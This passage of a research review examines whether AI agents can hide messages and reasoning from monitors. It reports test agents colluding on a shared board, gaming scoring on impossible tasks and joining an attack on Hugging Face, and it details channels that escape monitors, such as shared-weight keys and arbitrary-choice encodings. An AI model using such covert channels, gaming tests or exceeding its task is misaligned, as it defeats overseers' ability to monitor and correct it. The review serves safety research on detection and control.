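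The result suggests that coordination was a bigger obstacle for these models than reading hidden messages, though it doesn't show how much each kind of help contributed. This is fairly good news for developers, because they can monitor the scratchpad and keep agents from making private arrangements.

Newer models have less need to agree on a rule beforehand, since sessions of Claude Fable 5.1 could usually read one another's pictures without doing so. The need to agree was the main obstacle in 2025, and it is now weaker, though a monitor may also guess the rule.

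### Whether copies of a model share a private channel

Copies of one model might be better at coordinating through hidden messages if they tend to make the same arbitrary choices and other models don't. Their shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would then act as a secret key they never had to send each other.

A small set of experiments tested this idea on models from 2025. The researchers first gave the encoder and the decoder the same list of numbers as a key, and let the encoder decide how to use it. OpenAI's o3-mini was good at encoding short messages this way, but models from DeepSeek and Google decoded its messages as well as it did, so having the same weights as the encoder gave no advantage.

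In the next test, the researchers asked the model to choose its own key by naming a bird species in Latin, so the decoder had to think of the same bird. GPT-4.1 could still decode about half of its own messages, and other models did worse. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one species, it chose that species more often, and no other model could decode its messages.

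The chance that two models pick the same key shows why the fine-tuning helped. If a model picks key *i* with probability *pᵢ*, two copies of it will pick the same key with probability Σ *pᵢ*². A different model that picks key *i* with probability *qᵢ* will match a copy with probability Σ *pᵢqᵢ*. For the copies to communicate privately, the first probability must be high and the second low.

Suppose there are only three birds, and a model picks them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. Two copies of the model will pick the same bird 54 percent of the time. A model with the opposite preferences will match the first model 18 percent of the time, which is too often for the choice to work as a secret. But if training makes the first model pick one obscure bird 95 percent of the time, two copies will match about 90 percent of the time, and other models will hardly ever match them.

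Such a channel hides messages only from outsiders. The developer also has the weights, so it can run another copy of the model as a monitor, and that copy will probably choose the same bird. The channel is a more serious problem for a company that buys a model from one developer and monitors it with a model from another.

The same researchers also ran the whole process, with o3-mini writing a harmless-looking text and another model acting as overseer. The encoder made most of the mistakes, so reading was again not the main obstacle. It often got the arithmetic of its own encoding scheme wrong, though a model that could run code would avoid much of this. It also often ignored the key, so a reader without the key was at no disadvantage, and sometimes it just wrote an acrostic. The decoder rarely went wrong when it applied the right method, probably because it could tell from the sensible English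 that it had succeeded.

### Traits that pass without a message

Models can also influence one another without decoding anything. In a Live Science news article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reports that models picked up violent tendencies from other models' training data, although the data contained no references to violence. Harmless traits, such as a fondness for owls, can spread the same way.

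In the best-known example of what researchers call *subliminal learning*, a model that likes owls writes long lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to like owls too. The effect depends on both models starting from the same or nearly the same weights. The likely explanation is that training on the lists moves the second model's weights toward the first's, and when the two start from similar weights, this also carries over traits unrelated to the numbers.

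Subliminal learning differs from steganography, although in both cases innocent-looking text carries something that a human reader can't see. In subliminal learning, the teacher model doesn't choose anything to send, and the student model has no rule for decoding the text. If the student reads the numbers without training on them, it gets no message about owls. A test of decoding therefore wouldn't measure a model's exposure to subliminal learning.

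The remedies also differ. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would filter its synthetic training data (data written by models) more strictly for anything that could introduce bad behavior. A filter that looks for objectionable content will miss lists of numbers. It is more useful to know which model wrote the data, and to test that model for unwanted traits before training others on its output. OpenAI also plans to test teacher models this way, even if it never releases them.

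### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. However, they all installed software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. They could see traces of each other's activity there, and some began to leave messages.

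*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

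Some of the test's tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not produce the required result. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring program. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

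This fits the argument that ordinary incentives can produce collusion, but the agents helped each other more than would be predicted by Motwani and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that each agent tries to raise its own score. On the board, agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could ruin their chances. Many of these volunteers thought they had little chance left anyway, so they gave up less than it seems. The model behind most of the activity had also been trained to work with other agents.

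### Whether the agents disguised their messages

The agents wrote their messages as the names of new directories in Artifactory. The first one on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it wanted ideas because it was supposed to exploit a flaw whose output nothing else in the target program used. The agents started names with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those names at the top. The prefix made the messages easier to find, which is the opposite of steganography.

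The agents sent files by converting them to Base64 and splitting them across hundreds or thousands of entries, so some content was not readable at a glance. Anyone can reverse Base64, and Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Only 28 were of a type that suggests encryption. The agents used cryptography more visibly to sign messages, after one accidentally impersonated another. By July 13, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. Simmons's prisoners also needed to prove who had written a letter, but signing a message does not by itself hide anything in it.

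Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents also left tens of thousands of pieces of program code outside the board, on the public web. The report says these pieces were in hundreds of encodings and some were encrypted.

In the incident, one agent run had an outside service return information to it as an image, which the agent then decoded. It reported its findings on the board in the usual way, and OpenAI doesn't describe the image as a way for agents to talk to each other. The incident shows that agents will use images to carry data when that is convenient, but it isn't evidence that they passed each other hidden pictures.

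Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) calls the messages "secret", which is fair only in the sense that the people in charge didn't know about them. The agents put the messages where few people looked, and the OpenAI staff who did see them didn't act. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board in May. In late June, security staff traced unusual network activity to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and concluded that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

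Fortune also makes the agents' move from files to directory names sound more deliberate than it probably was, by presenting it as their answer to OpenAI's attempt to stop them. In the account by Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board was looking for program code when it found that it could create directories. It thought of using their names as messages seven hours later, and it didn't know that other agents had started a different board that day. The habit may have come from training, though, because OpenAI had trained the model while agents were using the earlier board.

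### Whether they would have hidden them if necessary

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for reasoning about how to avoid detection. They often found agents planning to get around automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of planning to deceive people. One agent did describe the board as "a covert mailbox among agents". Some agents also gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they proposed to Hugging Face's code, so they were able to disguise text that someone else was going to read.

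The search can't rule out hidden messages. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were running that same model. Artifactory also held about 18.8 million other entries without the "zz" prefix. The investigators, with help from an OpenAI researcher, concluded that these didn't look like deliberate communication, but a well-hidden message wouldn't either. The evidence shows that the agents could do what they did with open messages, so there is little that only hidden messages would explain.

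In a related case, agents had a stronger reason to disguise their messages and still didn't. The software developer Simon Willison describes agents that posted openly on public wikis from May 2026 and made about 13,000 edits in one week of June. When a human moderator began deleting their pages, the agents noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ" and posted a notice about where to find them.

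The calculation by Motwani and colleagues helps explain this. Open collusion scores worse than secret collusion only if overseers notice it. Open collusion is also easier, so agents have no reason to hide it when nobody is watching.

Hiding their messages would also have required these agents to write far more text. The file entries that the investigators give as examples each contain about 180 characters of Base64, or 1,080 bits. At one bit per word, hiding each entry would have taken over 1,000 words of cover text, and the agents posted about a million such entries. Every hidden message would also have risked detection. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. If all of these had been hidden, and a monitor had an independent one in 1,000 chance of spotting each, it would have had about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one. Hidden messages are better suited to agents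 that need to exchange only a little information, such as a price or a password.

Better monitoring could increase the incentive for models to hide their coordination. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during training and testing, and it is expanding its use of training rewards that discourage misaligned behavior. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level but the more serious kind rose sharply, so training can evidently make serious cases more common. If coordination still earns rewards and only visible coordination is penalized, training will favor agents that hide it. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and monitors that alert people without affecting the model's reward create less pressure to hide.

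### What the incident means for the three views

People who want to track the ability can argue that agents have already shown a willingness to coordinate. The agents began coordinating without instructions and continued for days, even though their reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. To collude secretly, they would also need the skill to hide messages and a reason to use it, and they could gain both quickly. But the agents needed no special decoding ability to read the messages on the board, so a poor score on a hidden-message test would not have been a reason to think this incident less likely.

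This supports those who would rather test for the harms directly. A developer could have learned more by putting many agents in a shared environment and checking whether they made contact and what they did next. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that monitoring relies on agents reasoning and writing openly, as these did, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that expect someone to read their messages.

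By a narrower measure, the steganographic gap was large under OpenAI's actual oversight because nobody was systematically reading the messages, though it would have been small against a competent reader with access to the board. The measure is useful here only if it uses the monitor actually in place.

Wijk and colleagues often couldn't interpret a message without a lot of context, but other agents seemed to understand it at once. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one model, and many were working on similar tasks, so they already had much of the context. They also came up with some of the same conventions independently. One agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9 that nobody used, and about five hours later another agent apparently reinvented the idea, which then spread. Copies of a model can therefore develop a shorthand that they read more easily than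 their overseers do, even if none of them is trying to hide anything. A test that asks a model to find a secret phrase in an ordinary paragraph would miss this, but comparing how well agents and monitors understand the same messages could detect it.

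## Whether models can reason in hidden text

Two agents that exchange hidden messages still have to work out what to send, and a monitor may be reading their chain of thought as they do. To hide a plan from that monitor, an agent would have to plan without writing anything down, or plan in text that appears to be about something else. The second skill is called steganographic reasoning, and models have mostly failed at it in published tests, even when they could hide messages well. They have succeeded with one kind of cover text, a list of arbitrary choices, and agents make many such choices in their ordinary work.

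### Why it is harder than messaging

One task that Schulz and colleagues gave their models is a shell game. Five cups stand in positions 0 to 4, with a ball under the cup at 0. "Rotate" moves every cup up one position, except the cup at 4, which moves to 0. "Double-Swap" exchanges the cups at 0 and 1 and the cups at 3 and 4. The sequence Double-Swap, Rotate, Rotate, Double-Swap moves the ball to positions 1, 2, 3 and then 4.

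A model that receives those four positions can hide them in, for example, the spacing of an answer about train times, and only has to keep its place in the list. A model that receives the moves must also decode its own text. To encode the third position, it must read the second from its earlier spacing, apply the next Rotate, and put the result into the spacing of the next words, while still writing sensibly about trains. If it misreads a position, every later one will be wrong, whereas a mistake in messaging may affect only one.

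| | Read the last value | Compute the next | Encode it | Write a convincing cover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | no | no | yes | yes |
| Encoded reasoning | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Steganographic reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Schulz and colleagues suspect that models struggle because they have to do all four at once. A model produces each token in a single pass through its network, and one pass may not have enough capacity for everything in the bottom row. Schulz and colleagues did not test this explanation. It fits less well with models' failure on encoding rules that use only one value per sentence, because a model could spread the work over the dozen or more words between values.

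### Ruling out internal computation

A model that hides its reasoning in a text and then answers correctly may have computed the answer internally, without using the text. Researchers therefore compare its score with a *no-written-reasoning baseline*, in which the same model must answer immediately. The model's score when it reasons openly in writing gives the upper limit.

A stricter comparison uses *filler*, meaningless text such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Filler contains no reasoning, but each extra token gives the model another pass to compute. If a model does no better with hidden reasoning than with filler, the hidden content probably isn't helping.

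Filler was once an easy baseline to beat. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let’s Think Dot by Dot*, cite evidence that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it. But Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 percent on competition mathematics and from 47 to 59 percent on arithmetic. The effect varies widely by model and task, so testers can't reuse a filler baseline from a different model or task. In Greenblatt's test, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53 to 32 percent, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that it raised the same model's accuracy on questions that chain three steps from 18 to 34 percent.

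Baseline accuracy without written reasoning is also rising. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and told them to answer immediately. Opus 4.5 got 46 percent right and GPT-5.5 got 99.8 percent, although the researchers had less control over how GPT-5.5 began its answers. A test that can distinguish hidden reasoning from internal computation in one model may therefore not work for the next.

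Models can also use internal computation to pursue a hidden goal. In another of their experiments, Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5 percent of those cases without filler and 44.5 percent with it, and its ordinary multiplications did not get worse. The rule requires very little computation, since the last digits of the two numbers determine whether the product is odd. Filler gave no significant gain on more complicated rules. A monitor would also see the filler, but could not tell from it what the model had computed.

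### An early gain, and a challenge to it

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reported some of the first evidence for hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track a state with two possible values through a series of instructions to keep it or flip it. It gave the right final state 72.1 percent of the time when it answered without encoding anything, 75.6 percent when the prompt told it to hide its working in the first letters of sentences, and 75.5 percent when the prompt told it to use word counts. The gain faded as the sequences got longer.

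Zolkowski and colleagues found that models could do some basic reasoning in conspicuous codes such as hexadecimal, but could rarely hide reasoning well enough to fool a monitor. They cautiously took these results as an early sign of the ability to reason in hidden text.

Schulz and colleagues noticed that the prompts with the request to encode also explained the hidden task again, in more detail than the baseline prompt did. To measure how much this extra explanation helped, they added a baseline that included it but had no request to encode. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used seven models of similar ability from the same period.

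Only two of the seven models did significantly better with the first-letter instructions than with the new baseline. The score of Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 58.0 to 70.0 percent, but the extra explanation alone raised it to 65.4 percent. The score of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from 49.4 to 57.9 percent, and the explanation accounted for about half of the increase. The word-count instructions gave no model a significant advantage over the new baseline.

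The rest of the first-letter gain held up in a larger test, at 5.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for GPT-5-nano. But the decoded texts contained no usable record of the hidden states. Qwen's first letters gave the right state 33 percent of the time and GPT-5-nano's 10 percent. Both did worse than guessing, which would give 50 percent, because the models seldom began sentences with the required kind of word. Qwen wrote about four and a half such sentences whether it had to track 3 states or 12.

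Extra room to compute wasn't the reason either. On the longest sequences, Qwen scored 58.3 percent with the first-letter instructions but 48.6 percent, about the same as the new baseline, when it wrote an ordinary answer before giving the state. Schulz and colleagues think the instruction to encode one step per sentence may prompt a model to go through the moves one at a time, even though it never writes them into the text, but they haven't tested this.

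A gain of three or four points over a baseline with a different prompt is weak evidence of hidden reasoning, and the decoded texts in the replication suggest another cause. Zolkowski and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could reasonably point out that nobody can now check what GPT-4.5 did, and that the criticism does not apply to their results with hexadecimal.

### Hidden reasoning against filler

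Karpov's *NEST* used both baselines and chose problems where written reasoning would help. The hidden problems were arithmetic expressions, long sums, simple equations and mazes, and the cover texts answered unrelated questions. For each model, Karpov looked for a difficulty at which the model usually succeeded with plain reasoning and usually failed without it, then kept only problems that fitted this pattern. GPT-5.4, for instance, always added 20 numbers correctly when it wrote out its working, but did so only 15 percent of the time when it had to answer at once.

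Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to hide their reasoning in the first letters of sentences. Karpov counted how often a model solved a problem this way that it couldn't solve by answering immediately or with filler text. The rate was at most 11 percent for every combination of model and problem type. When Karpov compared the methods on the same problems, models using hidden reasoning did about as well as when they answered immediately, and worse than with 400 dots as filler. Composing the acrostic seems to have hurt performance more than the extra text helped.

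The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw only the cover question and the answer. No combination was both accurate and hard to detect. The monitor tended to detect models that solved the hidden problem, and it missed others mostly because they weren't working on that problem.

The figure of 34 models comes from an easier test, in which a model had to encode a simple sequence such as 12, 15, 18, 21. Claude Opus 4.5 got 92 percent of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits in total, 79 percent with eight digits and 29 percent with sixteen. It mainly had trouble splitting multi-digit numbers into digits. When every number was a single digit, it encoded all the eight-digit sequences correctly, and the monitor almost never detected them.

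An earlier version of Karpov's paper, which tested 28 models, claimed that this counting test demonstrated steganographic reasoning in its simplest form. The current version treats counting as a test of encoding alone and concludes that prompting can't yet get frontier models to reason steganographically. The change makes sense, because if a sequence starts at 12 and goes up in threes, a model can produce the fourth number without reading the third from its own text.

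Later comparisons also make the negative result on real problems much firmer. The earlier version relied on 83 attempts at hidden mathematics, none of them successful. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers, but its encodings did not work, so it had probably computed the answers internally. The evidence is still limited, because Karpov used only prompts and only acrostics in the main test. Karpov had tried five encoding methods and found just one that most of the models could use. Claude Opus 4.7 was left out because it refused to encode anything.

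### Why the shell game is a better test

In addition to prompting, Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and fine-tuning on correct examples. They turned off the chain of thought and had models hide their working in the visible answer, because a failure in the chain of thought might show only that a model can't control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) describes this difficulty. GPT-5-mini monitored the texts, scoring each from 1 (nothing out of place) to 10.

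Some of their hidden tasks were *running sums*, which include the flipping state that Zolkowski and colleagues used. A state that starts at 0 and flips several times ends at 1 if the number of flips is odd. A model can therefore count all the flips at once, in any order, without using the states in between. It can fill in each intermediate state the same way, by counting the flips up to that point. So even if a model's hidden record of a running sum is perfect, the model may not have used it to reach the answer.

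The shell game is different because the order of the moves matters. Rotate followed by Double-Swap returns the ball to position 0, but Double-Swap followed by Rotate leaves it at 2. Together, the two moves can produce 60 arrangements of the cups. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, these arrangements combine in too complicated a way for a network of fixed size to track the ball internally through arbitrarily long sequences. Beyond some length, the model would have to write the position down and read it back.

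The theory doesn't specify where that point is, and ten moves could fall short of it, so the researchers also measured how well each model did without writing anything.

### Right at first, then guessing

Eight leading models attempted ten-step tasks after being given a description and two worked examples. Several could accurately hide values supplied to them without alerting the monitor. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, correctly encoded 87 percent of values with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models also had to compute the values, almost none were both accurate and inconspicuous. No model did better at the shell game when it hid its working than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 did do better when it could write its working in an undisguised code, so it could use written states when it didn't have to disguise them.

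The models encoded every position about equally well in messaging, but in steganographic reasoning they got the first few positions right and then did no better than chance. A model that read its own text could use the correct third value to work out the fourth. These models seem instead to have computed as many steps as they could internally, encoded the results as they would a message, and guessed the rest.

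Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B produced the same pattern. The hidden task was a running sum with five states. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps, with nearly perfect results on both. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it encoded 69 percent of the states correctly, about the same as the 70 percent a model would average if it got the first two states right and chose each of the other three by coin toss.

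The chosen encoding rule might have been a bad one, so the researchers let the model design its own. The model then scored 98 percent in encoded reasoning and 99 percent in messaging, but only 54 to 59 percent in steganographic reasoning over ten states. That is close to the 55 percent expected from a model that knows one state and guesses the other nine.

Two other studies had similar trouble. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025) found that small models could learn encoded reasoning through reinforcement learning but had surprising difficulty finding a simple steganographic form. Baherwani and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model two questions at once and rewarded it for devoting a smaller share of its writing to the second. The model padded its reasoning about the first question, which raised the reward just as well as hiding work on the second question there would have.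 When the researchers deleted that reasoning, the model's accuracy on the second question did not fall.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that training pressure can produce encoded reasoning, and *Steganography in Large Language Models* reports that it can produce hidden messaging. Both behaviours are easier than steganographic reasoning, and the training experiments give reason to doubt that steganographic reasoning will soon follow.

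### What fine-tuning can teach

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing the model thousands of correct examples. Schulz and colleagues trained six models with 30 to 975 billion parameters and counted the training steps each needed to encode 95 percent of the values correctly.

| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, reasoning |
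|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Models that learned steganographic reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn it as they took to learn messaging. This range excludes the failed runs, so it understates the typical difficulty. But the researchers stopped two of those failed runs, including the one with Inkling, the largest model, after only twice the messaging budget, so they are weak evidence about what more training would have done.

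Qwen's long training run on the running-sum task shows how suddenly the skill can appear. For the first 4,300 steps, Qwen never got all nine values of a sequence right. The share of sequences it got fully right stayed below 10 percent until about step 9,500, then passed 90 percent within roughly 900 more steps. Its accuracy on individual values had been rising slowly the whole time, so a tester who scored only complete sequences would have missed that warning.

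A high score still doesn't prove that a model uses its hidden text. To check, the researchers changed one value in a model's own text and let it continue. For example, if the instructions are "change, keep, change, change", the true states are 1, 1, 0, 1. If the researchers alter the second state to 0, a model that reads its text will continue with 1, 0, while one that computes the states internally will continue with the correct 0, 1.

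Whether Qwen relied on its text depended on which value was altered. When the first of nine values was altered, only 2.5 percent of its later values followed the error, compared with 80 to 95 percent when the altered value came after the fourth. Qwen can apparently compute three or four steps internally and depends on its text after that. The untrained models began to guess at about the same point.

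Other models were less consistent. On the running sum, 53 percent of Inkling-Small's later values followed the error and 24 percent returned to the true values. For Nemotron-3-Super, trained on the same examples, 28 percent followed the error and 43 percent returned to the true values, so it probably did much of the calculation internally. The altered texts were also unlike anything in the models' training, and many of the continuations matched neither pattern. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive.

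### The knapsack exception

In the knapsack task, a packing problem, the model records one state of a hidden running sum by including or leaving out item A. The model is supposed to try random packings and report the best, so a choice that carries a hidden state looks no stranger than any other.

Nine models attempted this with 24 hidden states and eight worked examples. GPT-5.5 encoded every position correctly and gave the right final state 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it answered without written reasoning and 50 percent for guessing. A running sum is normally a doubtful test because a model may be able to compute it internally, but the 46 percent baseline shows that GPT-5.5 couldn't do this for 24 flips. The other eight models fell to chance, most of them within the first few packings.

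The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 with filler in place of the packings, so the extra tokens in a list of 24 packings could have helped by themselves. They also did not put an error in its text to see whether it would follow it. But filler usually adds much less than 46 points, and the other models had room for just as many tokens. The result is hard to explain unless GPT-5.5 was using the packings to keep track.

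Reinforcement learning also taught the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to encode all nine states, in about 20 steps, when each correct hidden state earned a reward. Ordinary training wouldn't reward hidden states because nobody would be checking them, so the researchers also tried rewarding only the final answer. The same model then stayed near chance for all 40 steps, but a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100 percent accuracy by step 30. The larger model's hidden record became accurate over the same period without a direct reward, presumably because the record helped it get the answer right.

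This is the most troubling result in the study, but the prompt described the encoding rule to the larger model, so the model did not have to invent one. Its texts were also fairly suspicious. The monitor gave them an average suspicion score of 5.2, and the researchers count only scores of 3 or below as inconspicuous. The score had fallen to around 4 by the time training stopped, and it was still falling.

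Schulz and colleagues think the knapsack task is easy because the choices that carry the hidden states have no other work to do. The model doesn't need a good reason to pack item A, so it can use that choice entirely for the hidden computation. Results on hidden messages from *StegoBench*, a test of 18 ways to hide information in text, offer some support for this. Fine-tuning taught models the methods that required only a local choice of token.

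An agent's ordinary work contains many choices of this kind. Schulz and colleagues give the example of naming variables in a program. If an agent picks 50 names and has two equally natural options for each, it could record 50 yes-or-no states, about twice as many as in the knapsack test. But a running sum needs only one such state at a time, while an agent planning to copy itself to another server would have to keep track of much more. No published experiment has come close to hiding that much.

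### What skill at messaging predicts

A model that fails a messaging test can't use that encoding rule for hidden reasoning, but it might be able to use another. In Karpov's trials, GPT-5.4 encoded digits perfectly in the first letters of sentences but scored only 9 percent when it had to encode them in the spaces between words.

Success at messaging tells us much less about whether a model can learn to reason in hidden text. All six models that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned learned to hide given values, but only three learned to reason in hidden text on the running sum. Models that learned one skill quickly didn't always learn the other quickly. Qwen needed less than half as many steps as Inkling-Small to learn messaging on the running sum, but more than three times as many to learn reasoning. Inkling-Small was the fastest to learn both skills in the shell game, so the two learning speeds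 may be related, but five models are too few to establish that.

A model that can hide messages and reason in an undisguised code may still be unable to reason in hidden text. GPT-5.5 could do the first two separately but could not combine them in ordinary prose. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between translating a cipher and reasoning in it. Developers who want to know whether a model can reason in hidden text therefore have to test for it directly, using several kinds of cover text, including some with many arbitrary choices.

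This answer may not hold for long. Schulz and colleagues used their strongest training methods on small and mid-sized models and tested frontier models only with prompts. In the knapsack experiments that used prompts, and in those that rewarded final answers, only the more capable model succeeded. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers could not afford large reinforcement learning runs on frontier models and have asked the safety teams at the leading companies to try them.

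## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Better decoding might help overseers more than those trying to evade them, because a monitor can report any hidden message it can read. But monitoring is harder than receiving. A monitor has to search everything, often without the encoding rule, and avoid raising so many false alarms that people stop paying attention. Gemini-3.5-Flash decoded all 400 synonym-encoded messages when it had the rule, but as a monitor it rated the same texts as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

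Monitors also have advantages that don't depend on reading skill. A developer can inspect a model's internal activity, rewrite a text before passing it on, and watch what a model does after reading it.

### Detecting messages without reading them

Yan and colleagues review 60 methods of *steganalysis*, the detection of hidden messages, and only five can use large language models. Four of these fine-tune a model, and the fifth shows ChatGPT a few examples. But most methods for hiding messages in generated text already work with large models. Research on hiding is therefore ahead of research on detection, though this may only reflect where researchers have put their effort.

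Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured false alarms as well as successful detections. They took 104 ordinary answers written by two small open models and made three versions of each with a hidden message. In the first, software hid a bit in each token by choosing among the model's eight most likely tokens. The second used synonyms to hide one to four bits in the whole answer, and the third used invisible characters.

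The detector used two other small models to measure how predictable each text was. A statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples from other topics, combined these measurements with a few others into a score. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. When the detector flagged a text, another program rewrote it or removed the invisible characters. The table gives results out of 104 at two settings.

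| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers flagged | 1 | 35 |
| Token-choice messages stopped | 51 | 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 1 | 72 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 |

At the strict setting, the detector did no better than chance on synonym messages, because it flagged clean answers just as often. At the sensitive setting, it stopped most synonym messages but interfered with a third of the clean answers. If one answer in 1,000 carried a synonym message, the sensitive setting would raise about 490 false alarms for every message it stopped.

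The synonym messages held at most four bits, so a sender would have to spread a longer message over many answers or distort the text more.

Larger models might make better detectors than these, which had only 2 and 3 billion parameters. But even a larger model can do little to detect a hidden message when the text differs from an ordinary one by a single natural synonym. The detector had also trained on the kinds of message it had to find, so it might do worse on messages hidden by an unfamiliar method.

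Rewriting worked much better when it didn't depend on detection. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote every answer, only one synonym message and no token-choice message survived intact. Defenders don't need to be able to read hidden text to do this, but it also changes every answer without a hidden message and may lose important facts.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can also look for hidden reasoning inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's activity determines the next token. The *logit lens* treats an earlier layer's activity as if it came from the last layer, to show which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

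In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) used the logit lens to decode a model's reasoning without giving the decoding system the code. They collected examples of English reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, shifted each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of the encoded examples. The model then reasoned in this cipher but still answered in English.

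The model correctly answered 72 percent of 50 questions that each take two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, it has to identify Sally Ride and then California before answering Sacramento.

While the model was writing a word in cipher, some of its later layers often pointed to the English word. The match was closest around layer 58. Fang and Marks collected the most likely word at that layer for each token, removed repetitions, and kept only words above a confidence threshold. They gave the resulting fragments to a model with 8 billion parameters, described them as a corrupted transcript, and asked for a readable paragraph. A larger model then compared this paragraph with the true reasoning and scored the similarity from 0 to 10. Fang and Marks report "substantial accuracy" and plot the scores without stating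 an average. The confidence threshold improved the scores significantly.

The published examples show that the method recovers the gist but gets some details wrong. The reconstruction of the Sally Ride question follows the reasoning to Sacramento, but it adds a birth year that the model never mentioned and says Ride was born in Sacramento. Another reconstruction, about the secretary of state in 2009, names both Condoleezza Rice and Hillary Clinton, although the original reasoning mentions only Clinton. An overseer could use such a transcript to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't trust the names in it.

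The test was also fairly easy. The model learned from translations of its own English reasoning, so it may have kept reasoning in English and converted the words at the end. Fang and Marks point out that a code that emerged through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly. They also used the known translations to find out which layers worked best, which an overseer facing an unknown code couldn't do. Any monitor would also have noticed a page of cipher before decoding it.

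*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) comes closer to real steganography because it studies models trained to hide secrets in their output. The researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and recovered the secrets much more accurately from the final layers of these models than from the same layers of the original models. They also argue that testing only the text may not be enough, since a model can hide a lot of information while its output changes no more than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

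These methods give developers an advantage over the models they run. But a company that uses another developer's model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, and neither can someone checking a web page written by an unknown model.

### Messages that leave no statistical trace

Detectors like the one Dimgba and Williams built depend on some difference between texts with and without messages. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined a *perfectly secure* system as one in which there is no such difference. If *C* is the probability distribution of ordinary cover texts and *S* is the distribution of texts that carry messages, the requirement is

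*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)] = 0,

where *x* runs over the possible texts. *D* is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In that case, as Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, explain, no statistical test can reliably detect the message.

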